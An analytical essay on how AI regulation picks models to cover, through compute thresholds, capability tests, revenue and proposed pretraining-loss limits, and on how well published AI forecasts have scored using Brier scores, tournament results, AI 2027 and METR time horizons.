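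McCandlish said that the 10²⁶ threshold could miss capable models, and that because of it the rules had not covered an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported that threshold in SB 53 as a starting point but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than most competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of theirs. That makes the recommendation more credible, although a company also benefits from publicizing its efficiency.

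If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset only about 15 months of progress, roughly the time since Newsom signed SB 53. If California had switched to 10²⁵ in December 2026, the new threshold would be as out of date by March 2028 as the old one was when replaced.

The disclosure is also a problem for anyone hoping to enforce an international agreement by monitoring large computing centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had already concluded that inspectors would have to monitor more and more computing, or start by monitoring a lot of it. backslashN fears that unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train dangerous models, if they aren't already. Another commenter replied that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. They guessed that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and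 that newer methods are three times as efficient, so training an equivalent model would still take about 10²⁶.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds are meant to select models for closer review, not to settle whether a model is dangerous, and that regulators can change them. The American executive order used 10²⁶ operations only until the Commerce Department could write better criteria. In Europe, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below it. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation.

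This reply is weaker for California. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. Legislators also need to know that the threshold has stopped working. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, so anyone relying on public estimates would have thought that SB 53 covered more Claude models than it did.

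A fixed compute limit can also be too strict. A model trained in 2023 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations remains above the European threshold however ordinary its abilities become. As chips get cheaper, more developers will exceed it with models that are far from the frontier. This matters little if they only have to complete a short form and a few days of testing, but a licensing process could be ruinous for a university or a small company.

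### Capability tests and company size

Regulators could instead test what models can do to decide which ones to control. They would then be relying on demonstrated capability rather than a forecast, but the evidence would come late. By the time a model is ready for testing, its developer may already be using it internally, and somebody could steal it. The results may also be inconclusive, as Anthropic's were for Claude Opus 4. Ho and colleagues note that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months, so a benchmark score written into law would also go out of date. And unless regulators test every model, they still need a way to choose which ones to test.

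A company's size is easier to check than either compute or capability. SB 53 uses revenue to reserve its heaviest duties for companies that can afford them, but revenue is a poor measure of what a model can do. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing might never face those duties. Revenue also lags, because California counts the previous calendar year's. A company that grew from $40m to $560m in a year, the fourteenfold growth that Anthropic recently reported, would not face the extra duties until the following January.

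### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that AI companies should instead compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. The companies would agree on limits and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI by a specified amount.

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its *loss* on a token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average loss over a long text is the model's *log-perplexity*, and lower is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted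 in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

Unlike a compute limit, a limit based on the score would not become outdated as training grew more efficient, because better training methods show up in the score. But the score measures only how well a model predicts text. Pachocki does not know what the transformative capabilities will be, and inferring danger from a score still requires a forecast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

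Forecasting when models will reach a given score is just as hard. OpenAI published results for 13 models, tested on material from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Models would take 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the recent one. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data, but Mowshowitz doubts that it is.

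Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in response and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures, but objected to relying on loss as a limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of the progress between them.

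Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example. A company could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to the first Z in the test text, so its loss would be infinite, the worst possible score. Auditors would spot that trick but might miss subtler ones.

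Even honest companies' scores are hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 117, but one company splits it into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

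Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. They could also keep inventing better pretraining methods without using them. Larsen and colleagues worry that somebody could steal these methods, or that a company could use them to catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted. They still support the proposal because they think any delay now is valuable and companies could add other limits later. That is a reasonable case for using loss as one limit among several, but not as the only one, because a regulator who measured only loss could not have distinguished GPT-4o from o3.

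### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By early December 2026 members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

All three target "advanced" or "frontier" models, so their reach depends on how they define those words. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, based a developer's duties on its size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A definition based on 10²⁶ operations would exempt most of the Claude models released in 2026 from evaluation.

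Once a model is covered, the three proposals rely mainly on test results. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

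The SAFE AI Act would also let the government slow a company down based on a forecast, before any of the company's models had failed a test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. A limit on growth would also stay useful for longer than a fixed number of operations, because regulators can set it relative to the latest models. But they would still have to choose a measure of capability, and loss, compute and benchmarks all have the faults described above.

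Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill passed, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, training a model to a given level of capability would by then take about a fifteenth as much compute as when the bill passed.

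## How forecasts of AI have scored

A regulator who slows a company down before any of its models has failed a test is relying on a forecast. Memory is a poor guide to how reliable such forecasts are, because people remember the predictions that were spectacularly right or wrong and forget the rest. Since 2022, several groups have collected precise forecasts about AI and later compared them with what happened.

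### The Brier score

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the probability they stated and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. In 2022 a group of people with strong forecasting records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached it that July, so their score was

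(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95.

Specialists had said 8.6 per cent and scored 0.84. Anybody who had said 50 per cent out of plain ignorance would have scored 0.25.

A single bad score proves little, since an event with a true probability of 2.3 per cent still happens about once in 43 times. Over many forecasts, though, a good forecaster should be *calibrated*, meaning that about 20 per cent of the events she calls 20 per cent likely should happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that researchers examined about a million resolved questions on four platforms and found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but with systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

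The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Someone who thinks an event 30 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so and 0.57 for saying 90 per cent.

Nobody can score a forecast that AI "will transform medicine", because it has no date, no probability and no test of what counts as transformation. A precise prediction without a probability can be marked right or wrong, but a record of such predictions is hard to judge. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48 per cent hit rate would be excellent if most of the predicted events had seemed unlikely, but poor if they had seemed almost certain.

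### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecast comes from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict important events. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says the tournament ran from June to October 2022. ChatGPT came out the following month. The 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and pandemics or *superforecasters*, people who had predicted geopolitical events unusually well. They made forecasts on 172 questions and tried to persuade one another.

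By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Four concerned AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
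| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating each row as a yes-or-no question gives the superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.82 and the specialists 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50 per cent. But the same advances in language models produced all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

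Specialists may have done better on the AI questions because they expect faster progress than other people do, rather than because they understand AI better. The same expectation would explain why they did worse on the climate questions, where participants overestimated green technology and specialists overestimated it more. Specialists' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

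Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the trend line either. The easiest check for a manager who has only one expert's prediction is to ask how it differs from the recent trend and why.

The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. It had hoped to learn whose warnings about the distant future to believe, but the results favour neither the more worried participants nor the less worried ones.

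### Forecasts made since 2025

The institute now also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round, which included questions on company valuations and hiring. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the institute repeated one of the panel's first questions, from summer 2025. Repeating a question shows how forecasters change their minds, which a one-off survey can't show.

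Many of the panel's early forecasts were too low within a year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several with the results. Todd is a panellist and gives his own forecasts for the first two rows, where he had expected faster progress than most:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
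| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contest problems | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90bn by end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |

The worst miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though full validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, which gives a Brier score of 0.86 if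 the September solution holds up.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024, in case the faster one did not last. He also underrated small early gains. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent takes about as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20, so a system that still fails nearly every question may be only a few doublings from answering most of them correctly.

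His scorecard is not neutral, because he argued in March 2025 that AI could well match people at most kinds of work by 2030. But he includes his failures, such as a revenue forecast of $225bn for the end of 2026 that now looks too high.

### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They complained that most claims about the future were frustratingly vague, and they filled the story with numbers that others could check.

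The title of AI 2027 has misled some readers. 2027 was the authors' *modal* year, the single most likely one, and their median dates were later. A forecaster might give an event a 20 per cent chance of happening in 2027, 15 per cent in each of 2028 and 2029, and smaller chances in every later year. Her modal year would be 2027, though she would think the event only 20 per cent likely by the end of that year.

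The AI Futures Project, which produced the story, published its first review in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that reality was moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The group had expected the top score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5, less than a fifth of the way. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20bn, was slightly ahead of the forecast $18bn. Many of the story's descriptions were accurate, including that personal-assistant agents would struggle to attract users while coding agents spread. However, the story put the leading company three to nine months ahead, and the real race was much closer.

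The 65 per cent figure depends on the graders' choices. They averaged categories of prediction, whereas averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent and taking their median gives 84 per cent. On the length of coding tasks, progress was at 104 per cent of the pace in one of the group's trajectories, but 66 per cent of the pace in the trajectory on its published graph, which contained an error.

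By August 2026 the group had raised its overall estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. It had also stopped counting the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, so some of the improvement may come from the change of method. Todd, an outside grader, ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period. Its revenue forecast was much too low. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38bn a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65bn.

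The group then changed its view sharply. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The baseline was March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. They all now expect AI that could replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

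Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4 per cent. When a measurement contradicts a model so badly, either can be wrong. Suppose METR would have reported a doubling 80 per cent of the time if the speed-up was real and 20 per cent of the time if it was not. A forecaster who started at 4 per cent should then move to

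(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) ≈ 14 per cent.

That is far short of confidence. The forecasters can reply that they never fully trusted the model, and that simpler extrapolations also pointed to 2027 or 2028. But readers can't judge METR's estimate well for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

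The group's dates became later during 2025, but in April 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Good forecasters revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but graders should still score each dated version. Otherwise, a forecaster who revises often can later point to whichever version came closest. The story's main prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027, can't be graded yet.

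### Predictions by company leaders

In March 2025 Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records this as a miss. That verdict is fair if he meant all the code in the world by September 2025, but he did not say whose code he meant or how much a person could edit it and still count it as AI's. At Block in May 2026, AI made 15 per cent of changes to live code almost by itself. It may have drafted far more, so the verdict depends on which of the two is counted.

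Sam Altman wrote in January 2025, in a blog post called *Reflections*, that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produced. The ledger lists this as a miss too, but a generous grader could say that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had joined the workforce, since it was bringing in more than $500m a year by September 2025. Because Altman wrote only that this "might" happen, neither outcome would have proved him wrong.

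By September 2026, five forecasts in the ledger had been settled, and only the one about the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's about radiologists. The ledger collects the most publicized predictions, which are seldom the most careful, so its record may not reflect how well more careful forecasts have done.

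Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. His rule is that what they expect within six months takes six to 18 months. That is a small error for a software buyer, but a firm that dismisses staff six months before it expects AI to replace them could be short of people for a year longer than it planned.

### Software tasks, freelance projects and the wider economy

METR's *time horizon* has become the most quoted measure of AI progress. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which an AI system should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays people to do software tasks and times them, runs AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. One way to write such a curve is

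probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If *β* is 1, a system with a 27-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to 6.75 hours.

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated that it was up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, measured on new and harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

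The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

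METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people it times are new to the project, so they take longer than an experienced employee would. In November METR added tasks that require judgement, and AI did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

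The tasks AI can complete in practice may be much shorter than METR's chart suggests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of the chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. For the best models in September 2026, an extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. Naam says this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. However, the 26.7 hours is an estimate from a different index, not a METR measurement, and comparing the same models reduces the ratio to 33. Employees may also give AI tasks that nobody could do, which would make its horizon look shorter than it is. Even if these problems explain most of the gap, a company should not treat METR's figure as the length of job it can hand over to AI.

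The Remote Labor Index, created by Mazeika and colleagues, comes closer to ordinary work. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients once paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. That is about four doublings in 13 months, which illustrates Todd's point about small early gains.

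Gains like these can leave the economy almost unchanged for a while. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, an attempt by AI costs $10, and checking the result costs $50. If the AI's work is not good enough, the client hires the freelancer anyway. When AI succeeds with probability *s*, the expected cost of trying it first is

60 + 200(1 − *s*),

which is less than $200 only if *s* is above 0.30. At 2.5 per cent, trying AI first costs $255. At 41.3 per cent it costs about $177, a saving of 11 per cent. Most of the improvement since 2025 would have made no difference to this client's decisions, while a further rise to 80 per cent would halve the cost. A change could therefore come quickly once AI passes the point where it pays.

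In late 2026 large economic effects were still missing, both from the official productivity figures and from most executives' accounts of their own firms.

### Do people underestimate capability and overestimate its effects?

This common summary of AI forecasting fits much of the evidence. The tournament forecasters, the panel and the surveyed researchers underestimated what AI could do. Executives in McKinsey's surveys were more than twice as likely to predict AI-related staff cuts as to report them a year later.

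One survey found the opposite, with respondents overestimating a capability and underestimating an economic effect. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's progress in 2025, and Epoch AI helped to analyse their answers. The AI Futures Project reports that respondents expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 per cent by the end of the year, when it was actually 81, and that they underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

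The panel also underestimated how much people used AI at work. Todd reports that most forecasters did not expect large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. In the developer trial, economists and machine-learning specialists predicted that the tools would save participants a lot of time, but the tools slowed them down.

Much of the contradiction disappears when capability, sales and organisational change are considered separately. Outside forecasters have mostly been too cautious about test scores and sales, which can both rise without anyone redesigning a job. Executives have mostly been too hasty about staffing, which depends on reorganising work. Hinton made the same mistake about radiologists. Because these errors differ and largely come from different people, a firm can't correct every forecast about AI by adjusting it in the same direction.

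Forecasts can also be misjudged when they are scored too soon. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and in March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts had been much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast. The new tasks make the comparison imperfect, but that forecast was clearly better than she thought in March.

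### When acting on a forecast changes its score

Chip companies helped make Moore's law accurate by using it as a production plan, and AI companies do something similar with computing power. Of the 15 numerical predictions for 2025 that the AI Futures Project graded, seven concerned compute, and most of those were on pace. A forecaster who knows what chips companies have ordered can predict compute well without knowing what AI will do with it. The project sensibly gave those seven predictions less weight than the others, because they reflect budgets more than capability. Giving them equal weight is the main reason the project's grade rises from about 65 per cent to 75 or more.

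Safeguards can instead make a forecast less accurate. If governments respond to Lifland and colleagues' forecast of superintelligence in 2027 by imposing a pause, superintelligence may not arrive that year, and the forecast would then score badly because governments heeded its warning.

Staff cuts alone do not show that AI can do the work. Jack Dorsey predicted that most companies would soon follow Block in cutting staff, and if enough chief executives copied Block, he would be right whatever AI could do. To assess capability, a grader has to count customers served, errors and overtime as well as employees.

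Incentives distort forecasts. The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe only if they want a good average score. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe an event is 30 per cent likely, and the press will celebrate whoever comes closest. If they all say 30, each has a 1 per cent chance of winning. A forecaster who says 90 instead wins if the event happens, which is a 30 per cent chance. Failed forecasts get little attention, so a bold forecaster loses little by being wrong.

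Both sceptics and enthusiasts can misjudge AI's progress. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted AI's success in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one correct forecast, even an unlikely one, does not show that his next one will be right. Company leaders also have a reason to make optimistic forecasts, because they need to attract investors and staff.

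### Conditional forecasts and fixed dates for scoring

A *conditional forecast* states what will happen if people take a particular action, and graders score it only if people take that action. A security expert might say that a new kind of fraud has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding against a firm without a safeguard and a 10 per cent chance against a firm with one. If the firm buys the safeguard, graders score only the second forecast, so they don't penalise the expert for predicting a loss that the warning prevented.

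A single firm can test only half of the expert's claim. If 200 firms want the safeguard and the supplier can equip only 100 at first, it could choose them at random. If the fraud then succeeds against 57 of the 100 unprotected firms and 12 of the 100 protected ones, both forecasts were good and the safeguard prevented about 45 losses. Random choice matters because the firms that buy protection first may be the ones that criminals already target.

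Forecasters can also use a forecast's conditions to excuse a miss. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and three weeks after they published it, Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks. If 2027 passes without AI that can replace human researchers, the forecasters will have to say whether that delay was substantial. They could remove the doubt by stating now how long a slowdown must last to count.

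An employer could use the same method before cutting staff. It would write down the probability that AI will handle a given number of cases by a given date, within a set error limit and without extra overtime, and someone outside the project would check the result. Under this method, Commonwealth Bank of Australia would have had to check whether calls were falling before it cut 45 jobs, rather than learning afterwards from a union.

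Some outcomes are hard to define even with care. One of the tournament's questions asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and specialists 9 per cent. Relying on one person's judgement is crude, but it will let the institute score both groups in 2030.
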